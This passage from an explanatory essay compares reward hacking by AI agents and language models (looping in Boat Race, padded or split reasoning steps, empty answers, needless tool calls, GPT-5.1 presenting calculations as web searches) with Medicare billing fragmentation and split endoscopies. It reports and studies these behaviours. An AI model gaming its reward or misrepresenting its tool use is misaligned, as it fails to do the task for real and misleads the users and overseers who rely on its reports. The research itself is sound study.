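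They point out that it still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had no stated goal, and conclude that unclear instructions were not the main problem. That seems right, but the remaining shortfall could reflect poor navigation, since sailing more laps would also have raised the observed reward.

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, ran a more direct test by giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the map, the reward for each move and an instruction to maximize reward over 20 moves. With a fixed prompt, both models sailed laps in all three runs. They earned 10 points, the maximum for 20 moves, and a hidden score of 20. The loop would also have earned 10 points, so the models gave up no reward by choosing the intended policy. They may also have recognized the game, which has been public since 2017.

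Gallego then had the models revise their own strategy after every three attempts, looking only at the visible reward. In one run, Claude's average reward fell from 10 to 0 to −5, and its hidden score fell from 20 to 0 to −10. By the end, 15 of its 20 moves were counterclockwise.

Gallego presents this as reward hacking, but it looks more like a search for a better strategy that didn't exist, since a successful hack would have kept the visible reward at 10. The decline didn't happen in all three of Claude's runs, where final rewards ranged from −6 to 10. When Gallego also flagged each counterclockwise move as dangerous, Claude finished with perfect laps in all three runs.

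The same two models behaved differently when the unintended action earned more points. In Gallego's office version of the game, the model processes ten support tickets. Resolving a ticket earns 1 point and closing it without resolving it earns 3, but the hidden score drops by 1 for each ticket closed unresolved. With a fixed prompt, both models closed all ten this way, earning 30 points and a hidden score of −10. No ticket earned points twice, so this isn't an example of repetition, but it suggests that the models' good behavior in Boat Race may have depended on the intended and unintended actions earning the same number of points.

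### Training language models on the arrow squares

Çağatan and Zhao also used the observed reward to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used GRPO, comparing four attempts at a time. All four models ended up stepping on and off a single arrow square. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22, close to the maximum of 25, with a hidden score near 0. The 14-billion-parameter run ended early because of its cost, but had already settled into the same loop.

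Training made the two scores diverge without making the models sail worse. Before training, the models mostly bumped into walls or went the wrong way, with observed rewards between −24 and −36 and hidden scores between −23 and −29. For the two largest models, training raised the observed reward by roughly 46 and 57 points and the hidden score by roughly 23 and 29. The hidden score then stopped about 50 points short of what laps would have earned.

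Çağatan and Zhao blame a failure of exploration. They say the models found the loop immediately, GRPO reinforced it, and the models never tried the better policy of completing laps. That may well be what happened, but laps are better only by the hidden score. If one of four attempts had been perfect laps and the other three perfect loops, all four would have earned 25 points, and GRPO would not have favored the laps.

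They also suggest that GRPO is too coarse because it scores each attempt only by its total reward. But scoring each move separately wouldn't help in Boat Race either, because laps and loops earn the same reward at every move. Their experiments with finer scoring and with prompts that encourage exploration used other gridworlds. In Boat Race, they did try rewarding the models for varying their choices. A small bonus changed nothing, and one ten times as large made the models' output incoherent.

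Adding 1 point for each completed lap would help to separate the two explanations. Eight moves would then earn 5 points on a lap and 4 in the loop. If the models still looped, that would support Çağatan and Zhao's view that they don't explore enough. If they switched to laps, the main problem would have been the tie, which a better reward was enough to fix.

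## What do language models do when steps or tool calls earn reward?

Unlike the game agents, a language model solving a math problem usually controls where each rewarded step ends, so it can divide the same work into more steps. Some models have learned to divide their work this way during training. Others have learned to add useless steps, put a whole solution into one step, or stop before solving anything, depending on how the designers turned step scores into a reward.

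### How training finds a split

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each one partly at random, so eight attempts at the same problem will differ in wording and often in number of steps. Suppose they have 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 steps, and each step earns 1 point. The average is 5.25 points, so group-relative training makes the three longest attempts more likely and the other five less likely. The training adjusts the probability of every token in an attempt, including the tokens that end one step and begin another.

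The next attempts will tend to be a little longer, which raises the average. An attempt with six steps may now fall below it, so training favors seven or eight. This continues until the model reaches a length limit, extra steps stop earning points, or all attempts have the same number of steps and the algorithm has no differences to compare.

A correct answer usually earns reward too, and designers can make that reward much larger than the step rewards. But if the model gets a problem right in all eight attempts, or wrong in all eight, every attempt gets the same reward for its answer. The step rewards then decide which attempts training favors. Even small differences in step rewards can have a large effect, because GRPO scales them up when it divides by the standard deviation of the eight attempts' rewards.

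### Adding up the step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on math problems using the simplest combination of the two rewards. A correct answer earned 5 points, and each step also earned a score between 0 and 1 from a process reward model. During training, the model's solutions grew much longer, with many more steps.

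In one sample, the model had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It wrote steps that consisted only of "Understand pattern" or "Solve", and later steps that contained a single word or an emoji. The process reward model scored the first few steps above 0.9. It gave "Step nothing" only 0.13, but the step scores are summed, so any positive score raises the return, which reached 146.42. A correct answer adds at most 5 points and each step at most 1, so the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

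| Reward used in training | Passes through the problems | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0 | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 5 | 30.58% |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 1 | 11.16% |
| Correct answers and normalized step scores | 2 | 29.66% |
| Correct answers and normalized step scores | 5 | 12.36% |

A single pass with summed step scores cut the untrained model's accuracy by more than half. Normalizing the scores (subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation) only delayed the decline.

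The process reward model's training helps explain why it scored empty steps so highly. To label its training data, Gao and colleagues had a language model finish each partial solution eight times. If any of the eight reached the right answer, they labeled the latest step correct. This tests whether the problem is still solvable after the step, so a heading such as "Understand pattern" can pass without bringing the solution any closer.

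Gao and colleagues also checked the reward without training anything on it, and found that it already encouraged padding. They took a finished solution to a problem about baseball cards and either added steps such as "Step done." and "Step end." or copied a middle step several times. The summed reward was far higher for the padded versions than for the original, and was still higher after they subtracted a constant penalty for each step. Dividing by the number of steps also failed, because a solution could score higher by repeating its last sentence enough times.

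These extra steps are padding, because deleting them would lose none of the work. Gao and colleagues brought accuracy back up by limiting the total reward a solution could get from its steps.

### From the sum to the worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding up step scores is the main cause of such failures. Its process reward model, trained on human judgments of individual steps, gives incorrect steps negative scores. This should discourage useless or wrong steps, but it also makes any attempt at a solution risky.

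The example is a problem about rotating a complex number. The model wrote three steps about how to approach it and then six steps of calculation, some of them wrong. The table shows each step's score and its advantage, which determines how much training raises or lowers the step's probability. The table leaves out the comparison with other attempts.

| Step | Score | Advantage under a sum | Advantage under a minimum |
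|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When step scores are summed, each step's advantage is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Training therefore makes the planning more likely and the calculation less likely, including the two calculation steps with high scores. The whole attempt earned 2.54 points, but the three planning steps alone would have earned 2.71. A model can learn from such comparisons to describe how it would solve a problem without solving it. This is the first of three failures that Cheng and colleagues report.

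Their alternative comes from another use of process reward models. People who use them to pick the best of many finished solutions commonly rate each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues train on the same measure. If $w$ is the worst of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ onward is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

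Every step up to the worst one shares the blame for it, and later steps get neither credit nor blame. The return also stays within the range of a single step's score, whereas a sum can grow with every step the model adds.

In practice, they use a smooth version that replaces each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

and then adds up the results. Low scores get more weight, and a smaller $T$ concentrates that weight on the lowest. The table uses $T = 1$, so the other steps still count for something. In training, $T$ was 0.1. With either value, the flawed attempt as a whole becomes less likely, and in the table the first incorrect step loses the most.

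Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the sum collapsed at step 25, even when correct answers also earned reward on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy on five math benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved version of the model averaged 49.3% without any reward for correct answers, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding only correct answers.

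That 49.3% depends on stopping training in time. Every run that relied only on the process reward model eventually failed, at step 270 in the main example. The language model began to answer math problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. This kind of process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for "Thank you." can't reflect the fact that no solution follows.

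Taking the minimum can't prevent this failure, and it encourages the model to stop early. In the complex-number example, ending after the planning steps would have given a minimum of 0.75 instead of −0.70. Every further step risks lowering the minimum, so the safest response is the shortest one that the process reward model scores highly.

Cheng and colleagues avoided the failure by also rewarding correct answers on 800 of their 8,000 problems. The clearer benefit of this change is that the run stayed stable. It also raised the best average to 53.3%, but almost all of that improvement came from one benchmark. On the other four, the three ways of training differ by less than one point on average.

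Checking answers didn't completely stop padding. In another run on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores and kept the reward for correct answers. At training step 361, long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed four steps later. When the researchers stopped rewarding responses that their repetition detector caught, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

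### Cutting a calculation into smaller steps

Taking the minimum of the step rewards can penalize a model for writing more steps, whereas taking the average lets it dilute its mistakes. *ScalePRM* provides the clearest evidence that a language model will learn to dilute them by splitting its work into more steps.

The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 113,000 example solutions so that it would mark off its own steps. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 math problems, making 16 attempts at each. A process reward model based on a larger language model judged each step correct or incorrect and gave a verdict on the final answer. Under one of the rules they tested, a solution in the required format earned

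$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

points, where $k$ of its $n$ steps were correct and $y$ was 1 if the process reward model accepted the answer and 0 if it didn't.

The average number of steps rose steadily during training, along with the reward. In a problem that *ScalePRM* prints in full, the model must add up all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. Its solution had 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270, and it reached the right answer, 70, both times. The doubling comes from this one example.

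Much of the increase came from splitting steps into smaller ones. The earlier solution converts 17 in base $b$ to $b + 7$ in a single step. The later one introduces the number, writes it as $1 \cdot b + 7$, and simplifies that to $b + 7$ in three separate steps. Nine steps of the later solution cover what two covered in the earlier one. Other steps are padding, such as the opening statement that we need to understand the problem and the notation.

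The extra steps could gain the model very little on this problem. When step scores are averaged, splitting steps raises the score only if some step fails, and one failed step lowers it by about 0.021 points in a 19-step solution and 0.010 in a 39-step one. The longer solution does contain a slip that the shorter one doesn't. It lists 14 among the divisors of 56 greater than 16, then has to rule it out.

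The larger incentive probably came from problems the model was getting wrong. For example, suppose four attempts all reach a wrong answer with one incorrect step each. Three have five steps and earn 0.32 points, and the fourth has ten steps and earns 0.36. GRPO strongly reinforces the longest attempt even though the difference is small. The model may have learned to write more steps on problems like these and then done the same on problems it could already solve.

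This rule led to the lowest test accuracy of the four that *ScalePRM* compares. A rule that used only the verdict on the answer averaged 41.13% on three benchmarks. *ScalePRM* attributes the difference to the growing number of steps. That is plausible, but the step scores could also have lowered accuracy by passing on the process reward model's mistakes, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

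Another of the four rules produced even more steps, although it doesn't reward them. It scores each attempt by the verdict alone and uses the step judgments to choose which parts to change. Training strengthens the correct steps of a relatively successful attempt, weakens the incorrect steps of a relatively unsuccessful one, and leaves the rest alone. Without a penalty for extra steps, the step count grew throughout training.

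According to *ScalePRM*, the process reward model performed poorly on very long solutions and marked few of their steps incorrect. This rule doesn't penalize a failed attempt if none of its steps are marked incorrect. Splitting could therefore help a model avoid penalties, even when no step earns a reward.

### Putting everything into one step

*ScalePRM* also tested a rule that had the opposite effect, and the model learned to put its entire solution into a single step. Under this rule, each correct step earned $1/K$ points and each incorrect step lost $1/K$, where $K$ was the number of steps in the solution. These points made up a fifth of the training signal, and the verdict on the answer made up the rest. A flawless solution earned 1 point in total from its steps regardless of how many it had, so splitting or merging them did not change that total.

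The researchers explain that a single correct step receives the full point, while several steps each receive a fraction of it. Those fractions still add up to 1, so splitting the point can't fully explain the behavior. The rest of the explanation is that the training algorithm subtracts the average step reward from each step's reward before adding the results together.

Suppose two entirely correct solutions, one with a single step and one with four, each earn a total reward of 1. The single step gets 1 and each of the four steps gets 0.25, so the average over all five steps is 0.4. Subtracting this average leaves the single step with 0.6 and each of the other four with −0.15, or −0.6 in total. Training therefore favors the one-step solution and discourages the four-step one, even though both earned the same reward.

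The process reward model made merging steps even safer for the language model. It tried to divide the single large step into parts but typically marked the first part correct, so the language model could collect the reward for a correct step as long as its solution started well.

The second of Cheng and colleagues' three failures was the same problem. In one version of their method, they subtracted an average once per step, and the model ended up writing one step with an enormous number of tokens. Subtracting the average per token instead solved the problem. A designer who checks only the reward rule for an incentive to split or merge can therefore miss one that the training algorithm adds.

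### Tool calls that cost nothing

Tool calls have clearer boundaries than reasoning steps, but an agent still decides how many to make. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer chemistry questions with tools. A typical question asks for a compound's molecular weight, which takes one call to find the compound's database number and another to look up the weight by that number. The questions need 3.15 calls on average, and each comes with a reference list of the correct calls.

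One reward was the share of the calls on this list that the model made with the right arguments, with no deduction for other calls. Three other rewards also measured precision, the share of the model's calls that were right. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on each reward for 100 steps, without first showing it example solutions, so that the reward was the only signal.

| Reward | Calls per question | Calls to a tool already used | Attempts that ran out of budget without an answer |
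|---|---|---|---|
| Share of needed calls made | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% |
| Three rewards that include precision | 3.06 to 3.16 | 0.6% to 3.9% | 0% |

The budget was 16 turns, so the model must sometimes have made several calls in one turn.

The extra calls under the first reward are padding. Each needed call counted once, so the model couldn't earn more by repeating or splitting it. Unnecessary calls earned nothing but weren't penalized, and any extra call might turn out to be on the list. Before training, the model made roughly three calls per question and used about 86% of the needed tools. Training raised that share to 98% and increased the number of calls about sixfold.

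The model also earned nothing extra for stopping, because the reward depended only on its calls. An attempt that made every needed call and then ran out of budget earned as much as one that made those calls and answered the question.

The rewards with precision use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ with the share of needed calls made, $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A model that makes exactly the three calls it needs scores 1. If it also makes 15 unnecessary calls, its precision is 1/6 and its score drops to about 0.29. Two of the three rewards still ignored the final answer, but the model now had to stop calling tools to keep its precision high, and it did so by giving an answer.

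This is strong evidence that the missing penalty caused the extra calls, because Dariani and colleagues changed the reward and kept the model, the questions and the length of training the same. But the remedy is hard to apply outside benchmarks, because it needs a list of the right calls for every question, and a task such as a customer's bug report doesn't come with one.

### Calculations presented as searches

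*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case of relabelling that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1 after releasing the model. GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator but presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking".

In an earlier account, which Longterm Wiki dates to December 2025, OpenAI blamed calculator hacking on a training bug that "inadvertently rewarded superficial web-tool use", according to a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader. In the same passage, OpenAI attributes most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behavior after release to calculator hacking.

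The bug rewarded one kind of event, using the web tool, and the model presented other work as that event. The agent in the ticket example does the same when it files a documentation fix as a bug. It's unclear whether the model earned the reward for every browser call or just for using the browser at all, so the web tool case doesn't show whether a model would split one calculation into several calls.

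The behavior continued in later models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They found calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. Before the model's release, they had forecast 1.7 per 100,000 by having it answer older conversations. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test and real environments, and suspect the main cause was that a different software pipeline generated the test responses. GPT-5.4 may have inherited the behavior from earlier models or learned it anew.

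A reward for the final answer can also lead to relabelling. In some runs, *ScalePRM* used the process reward model's score as the reward and did not require a fixed format. When one problem asked how long a walk would take, the model answered 2.5 instead of the correct 204 minutes, then added an unrelated exercise about multiplying a matrix by a number and solved it. The process reward model scored the response on the added exercise and gave it full marks. With two of the three process and outcome reward models that *ScalePRM* tested, rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

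### Redundant calls without a reward for calling

Agents also make needless tool calls when they are not known to have been rewarded for making calls. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take long chains of searches and other tool calls. They found that 82.8% of the attempts included at least one call that the model could have left out or merged with the call next to it. Those attempts averaged 5.7 such calls.

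Some of these calls were splits. The researchers count "one acquisition split into several" among calls that bring no new information, along with aimless searches and second checks of confirmed facts. They put near-exact repeats of earlier calls in another category. The 82.8% includes all of these, so it isn't the rate of splitting alone.

Ye and colleagues made this diagnosis before applying their own training. They attribute the extra calls to rewarding only a correct final answer, rather than to a reward for calling tools. An agent rewarded this way has reason to keep exploring, they point out, since another search might help and carries no penalty. Extra calls carried no penalty in Dariani and colleagues' experiment for the same reason.

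The diagnosis relies on a judge that could see the whole attempt, and a search that looks needless afterwards may have been a reasonable guess at the time. Later training provides some independent support for the diagnosis. When Ye and colleagues rewarded the smaller of the two models for using fewer calls, its average fell from 8.26 to 3.42 calls per question, while its success rate on GAIA barely changed, from 40.2% to 39.8%. On the 37 questions it answered correctly in every run before and after training, it made 57.5% fewer calls. But the same model lost accuracy on four other benchmarks with simpler questions, so training had also removed calls it needed.

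Showing that a reward caused redundant calls requires a comparison with the same model before training or under a different reward; a large number of such calls isn't enough. *ScalePRM* and Dariani and colleagues provide this comparison, but CARE-PO's diagnosis alone does not.

Penalizing tool calls can go wrong in the same way as dividing by the number of steps. Ye and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, OTC-PO, which measures each attempt against the correct attempt with the fewest calls in its group. That minimum falls as the model learns to use fewer calls, and a single lucky guess can lower it to zero. After 300 training steps with OTC-PO, a model with 27 billion parameters was making 0.01 tool calls per attempt. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not collapse.

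## What happened when doctors and laboratories were paid per service?

A medical provider paid per service may earn more by splitting either the bill or the care. A laboratory that runs 14 tests on one blood sample can send the insurer one billing code or 14, and the patient notices no difference. A doctor who needs to look at a patient's stomach and colon can do both in one session or have the patient come back another day.

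Extra codes cost a laboratory almost nothing. A second session costs more overall, but part of the burden falls on the patient, who may need another sedation and another day off work, and the doctor collects another fee.

Investigators can catch a split bill by comparing it with what the laboratory did. Split care is harder to judge because both sessions took place and both claims are accurate. Investigators would have to determine whether the patient needed to come twice, and insurance claims contain little evidence of that.

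### One blood sample, many codes

Suppose a doctor orders a comprehensive metabolic panel, a common group of 14 blood tests. A nurse draws one sample, and a laboratory machine runs all the tests on it. The laboratory bills either one code for the whole panel or 14 codes, one per test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, explains in *Medicare Laboratory Tests* (2018) that running several tests this way costs little more than running one.

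Before 2018, Medicare paid the same amount whichever way the laboratory billed. The private contractors that process its claims counted how many of 23 common tests the laboratory had run and paid according to that number. In 2017, Medicare paid $7.15 for two tests, $9.12 for three, and $16.64 for all 23. The third test added $1.97, and each test after that added about 38 cents on average.

A price that flattens out like this would normally reward splitting, but Medicare added up the tests before pricing them. Medicare needed only the patient and the date to tell which tests belonged together. It applied its discount when a laboratory billed several of these codes for one patient on one day, according to *Medicare Laboratory Test Expenditures Increased in 2018, Despite New Rate Reductions* (2020), a report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the federal health department's internal watchdog.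 The low price of additional tests also gave laboratories little reason to run unnecessary ones.

### The laboratory settlements of the 1990s

This method works only if the contractors add up the tests, and in the early 1990s they didn't do so reliably. According to GAO's *Medicare* (1998), an audit found significant overpayments, and in 1994 Medicare required its contractors to install automatic checks for tests billed separately. Patients were unlikely to notice a split bill because they paid nothing for laboratory tests and Medicare didn't tell them when it had paid for one.

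By then, one large company, National Health Laboratories, had already pleaded guilty to fraud, in December 1992, and agreed to repay $111 million. Grob (2000) describes the scheme in *Medicare Payments for Clinical Laboratory Services*, a statement on behalf of the Inspector General. The company combined its most profitable tests with tests that doctors often ordered, in groups it called profiles. It encouraged doctors to order the profiles instead of the individual tests their patients needed. It then billed Medicare the full price of each unnecessary test, as if the doctors had ordered it separately.

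Running the unnecessary tests was padding, and billing them separately was fragmentation. The padding would have earned little without the fragmentation, because an extra test inside a bundled price adds very little to the payment. Damon Clinical Laboratories also combined the two. It added three tests to panels that doctors commonly requested, then billed Medicare for the panels and separately for the added tests.

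Laboratories could pad some bills without doing any extra work, because blood-count machines automatically calculate extra figures from the counts they measure. According to the government, Dearborn Regional Clinical Laboratories billed Medicare for these figures even though doctors hadn't ordered them. The company paid $500,000 to settle. Two larger companies, Corning and Unilab, paid $11 million over similar billing but denied wrongdoing.

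After the National Health Laboratories case, federal and state investigators examined the other large laboratories in an operation called LabScam. Damon agreed to pay $119 million in October 1996, or three dollars for every dollar stolen, according to Grob. Laboratory Corporation of America agreed to pay $187 million a month later, and SmithKline Beecham Clinical Laboratories paid $325 million in February 1997. By then, enforcement against laboratories had recovered more than $800 million and led to the conviction of three corporations, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ and HHS Highlight Latest Efforts to Fight Fraud by Clinical Laboratories* (1997).

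These totals don't show how much laboratories earned by splitting bills. The SmithKline settlement covered unbundling as well as kickbacks to doctors, false diagnosis codes, double billing, and charges for tests the laboratory never ran. The amounts also include fines and penalties, and companies often settle to avoid a trial. The cases are good evidence that large laboratories split bills when they could earn more by doing so. But they are little help in estimating how common this was, and they include no comparison with laboratories that had nothing to gain from splitting.

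Grob reports that laboratories billed Medicare for 232 million services in 1988 and nearly 652 million in 1998, while annual spending rose from $2.8 billion to between $3.4 billion and $4.7 billion. The average payment per service therefore fell from about $12 to between $5 and $7. Splitting could produce this pattern, since it turns one service into several cheaper ones. But Medicare also lowered its maximum prices during those years, and doctors may have ordered more tests, so these totals don't establish whether splitting was the cause.

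### The hospitals' defense

Investigators also pursued hospital laboratories, where the line between fraud and honest billing was less clear. In Ohio, a federal prosecutor noticed unusually high numbers of blood chemistry tests on one hospital's claims. His office later learned that some of the state's hospitals had hired a consultant who advised them on maximizing their payments. The office had Medicare's contractor search the claims of about 40 hospitals for tests billed separately.

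The prosecutors then reviewed the medical records of 50 patients from 15 hospitals and interviewed hospital staff to check whether the codes matched the work. They found that hospitals always used automated equipment for the blood chemistry tests it could run. A claim that listed these tests one by one therefore misdescribed how the hospital had done them. By May 1998, 80 Ohio hospitals had agreed to pay more than $22 million in total.

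The hospitals replied that Medicare's instructions were misleading and contradictory, and that working out the correct payment was the contractor's job. They also argued that the prosecutors had misread some of the data. Many older claims didn't record the date of each test, so tests from two days could look like one split panel in a search. Ohio's contractor estimated that at most about 15% of laboratory claims covered more than one day. In any case, most Ohio settlements relied on the hospitals' own audits, not the prosecutors' search.

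A hospital could also have a good reason to bill tests one by one. The coding manual distinguished automated groups of tests from tests that a laboratory runs individually because a doctor needs the results immediately. Two claims with the same codes could therefore be for different work.

The hospitals had a stronger complaint about how prosecutors used the law. The False Claims Act allows penalties of $5,000 to $10,000 for each false claim, although many Medicare claims are for less than $100. Texas prosecutors sent hospitals letters that threatened legal action but left out the supporting claims data, and officials later admitted to GAO that some letters had been too aggressive. One hospital spent more than $25,000 defending itself over $15,425 in alleged overpayments. Relias Media's *GAO* reported that the Justice Department later dropped 351 of these cases. The number of accused hospitals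 is therefore a poor measure of how many split their bills on purpose, although a dropped case doesn't show that the hospital billed correctly.

### When Medicare stopped adding up the tests

In 2018, Medicare accidentally created a much better experiment on how laboratories respond to payment. The Protecting Access to Medicare Act of 2014 required Medicare to base its price for each laboratory test on what private insurers paid. Because the law referred to payments for individual tests, Medicare's administrators weren't sure they could still pay a single price for a group of tests. From January 2018, their contractors stopped grouping tests that laboratories billed separately.

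The codes for whole panels kept their lower prices, so the same work now had two prices. A laboratory received $13.04 if it billed a comprehensive metabolic panel under its panel code, but could receive $81.91 if it billed the 14 tests separately.

Splitting was profitable because the same tests had a much lower price under another code, not because each test had a fixed price. Separate prices also made padding more profitable, because an extra test could now earn the laboratory several dollars and still cost it very little.

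Less common groups of tests had no panel code, so Medicare paid more for them even if laboratories changed nothing. In 2016, it paid an average of $6.82 for claims that combined two common kidney tests, creatinine and urea nitrogen. In 2018, the separate prices of the two tests totaled $11.21.

GAO estimated that this change could cost Medicare up to $10.3 billion from 2018 through 2020. Nearly all of that would come from the panels with their own codes. If every laboratory listed the tests separately, Medicare would spend $13.5 billion on those panels instead of $3.3 billion. GAO said it didn't know how many laboratories would switch.

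NILA, a trade group for independent laboratories, objected in *GAO Report on Implementation of PAMA Fails to Base Recommendations on Facts*. It called GAO's estimate "wild speculation" because the estimate assumed that laboratories would split every panel. That would be a fair criticism of a forecast, but GAO hadn't offered the estimate as one.

The claims for 2018 suggest that hardly any laboratories switched. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that Medicare spent $194 million on the 23 tests that year, $82 million more than in 2017. The higher price accounts for the whole increase, since the average payment per test rose from $3.49 to $6.08 while the number of tests fell by about 53,000.

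We can use these figures to estimate how much splitting could have gone unnoticed. At $6.08 each, $194 million pays for about 32 million individual tests. In the same year, laboratories billed 41.6 million comprehensive metabolic panels under the panel code. If they had split another 416,000 panels, 1% of that number, into 14 codes each, they would have added about 5.8 million individual tests, an increase of 18%. Instead, the number of individual tests fell by about 0.2%. Doctors might have ordered fewer individual tests that year, which would hide some splitting, but only a large drop would hide much.

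This is the strongest evidence here about how laboratories respond to payment, because the price changed sharply on a known date. It lacks a comparison group and covers only one year. Still, laboratories could have earned about $69 more per panel by listing the tests separately, and almost none seem to have done so.

The claims don't show why. Medicare's billing guidance for 2018 still allowed laboratories to use the individual codes. But the health department told GAO that its policy was to pay the panel price however a laboratory billed, so laboratories may have expected to return the extra money. They may also have remembered the settlements of the 1990s, or not wanted to change their billing systems for an opportunity that Medicare was likely to remove.

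In January 2019, Medicare began requiring laboratories to use the panel code where one applied, and told its contractors not to pay when a laboratory individually listed all the tests in such a panel. But it continued to pay test by test for panels without a code, and GAO found that this was still the case in December 2023. The HHS Inspector General had advised Medicare to ask Congress for the power to control the cost of these tests. Medicare neither agreed nor disagreed, and the Inspector General's latest record, due for an update in July 2025, still listed the advice as unimplemented.

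### When software chooses the codes

AI coding software reads a doctor's notes and suggests which codes to bill, so it can change a bill without changing the care. If a clinic bills more items per visit after adopting it, the higher count alone doesn't show whether the software is splitting services or finding work that the doctor did but forgot to bill.

A clinic could test this by having the software and human coders code the same old records. The care has already happened, so any difference in the number of items must come from the coding. An auditor could then check each extra item against the notes and the insurer's rules.

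If the developer trains the software with a reward for each code that an insurer pays, the software is an agent with an event reward. It could learn to split services without anyone at the clinic intending to overcharge, and the clinic might notice only that its income had gone up.

### Two endoscopies on two days

In an upper endoscopy, a doctor passes a camera down the throat to examine the esophagus and stomach. A colonoscopy examines the colon with a camera inserted through the anus. Some patients need both, and a doctor can often do them in one visit. But the doctor then bills one of them at a lower rate, and so can earn more by doing them on separate days.

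Hashem El-Serag and colleagues studied 12,982 Medicare patients who had both procedures within 180 days. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 65% had them on the same day, 18% had them on separate days within a month, and 17% waited longer. The Hospitalist's *Financial Incentives Discourage Bundling of Endoscopic Procedures* describes an earlier analysis of the data, in which nearly 30% of the separate procedures were no more than four days apart.

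Those short gaps are the most suspicious part of the data. If a patient has a colonoscopy in March and needs a second procedure for stomach pain that develops in July, nobody could have planned both for one visit. A new symptom is a less likely explanation when the procedures are three days apart, although the first might have revealed a reason for the second.

El-Serag thought that clinical necessity was unlikely to explain the separate visits. In the published paper, quoted in MDedge's *Despite benefits, 'bundling' endoscopy is not norm*, the researchers accepted that referral patterns and medical reasons might have prevented some same-day procedures. But the pattern remained after they adjusted for the reason for the procedure, and practice varied widely between regions, which they took as signs of doctors' discretion. El-Serag told MDedge that convenience and patients' requests were possible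 explanations, along with the lower payment.

In a larger study, *Same-Day vs Different-Day Elective Upper and Lower Endoscopic Procedures by Setting*, Wang, Hutfless and colleagues (2019) compared hospital outpatient departments, independent surgery centers and doctors' own offices, where doctors have different financial interests. They examined about 4 million pairs of procedures that Medicare patients had within 90 days of each other between 2011 and mid-2018. Some doctors worked in more than one setting, so the researchers could also compare the same doctors in different places. The table shows the share of pairs that doctors did on separate days.

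| Setting | All doctors | Doctors who also worked at hospitals | Those same doctors at hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital outpatient department | 13.6% | – | – |
| Surgery center | 22.2% | 19.4% | 14.1% |
| Doctor's office | 47.7% | 37.4% | 15.8% |

The last two columns are the most informative. The 993 doctors who worked both at hospitals and in offices were more than twice as likely to separate the procedures in an office as at a hospital. The gap between offices and hospitals is 34 percentage points among all doctors and still about 22 among those who worked in both, so differences between doctors can't explain most of it.

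Money is a plausible explanation. An endoscopy can bring in a facility fee as well as the doctor's fee. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *When Possible, Upper and Lower GI Endoscopies Should Be Done on Same* (2019) says the researchers theorized that doctors might separate the procedures partly because they receive a share of the facility fees. A doctor who owns a share in a surgery center could then gain both a larger professional fee and a share of the facility fee from a second visit, whereas a doctor working at a hospital would usually gain only the larger professional fee.

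But the settings also differ in ways unrelated to payment. Doctors may choose the hospital for patients who urgently need both procedures or who need closer monitoring. An office may have shorter appointments or less support for long sedation. Comparing the same doctor's work in both settings doesn't remove these differences, because the doctor decides where to treat each patient.

Wang and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses, the reason for the procedure and several characteristics of the doctor. The odds of procedures being done on separate days were still about twice as high in offices as in hospitals, and 1.27 times as high in surgery centers. This pattern fits the payment incentive, but the study can't show that payment caused it, because claims data don't include everything a doctor knows about a patient.

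Patients with at least five other health conditions had 25% lower odds of having the procedures on separate days, which counts against the idea that doctors mostly separate them to protect frail patients. But patients aged 85 to 94 had 10% higher odds than those aged 65 to 74. Doctors may also have reasons to avoid sedating a very sick patient twice, so we can't infer from the low rates among these patients what doctors would do with healthier ones.

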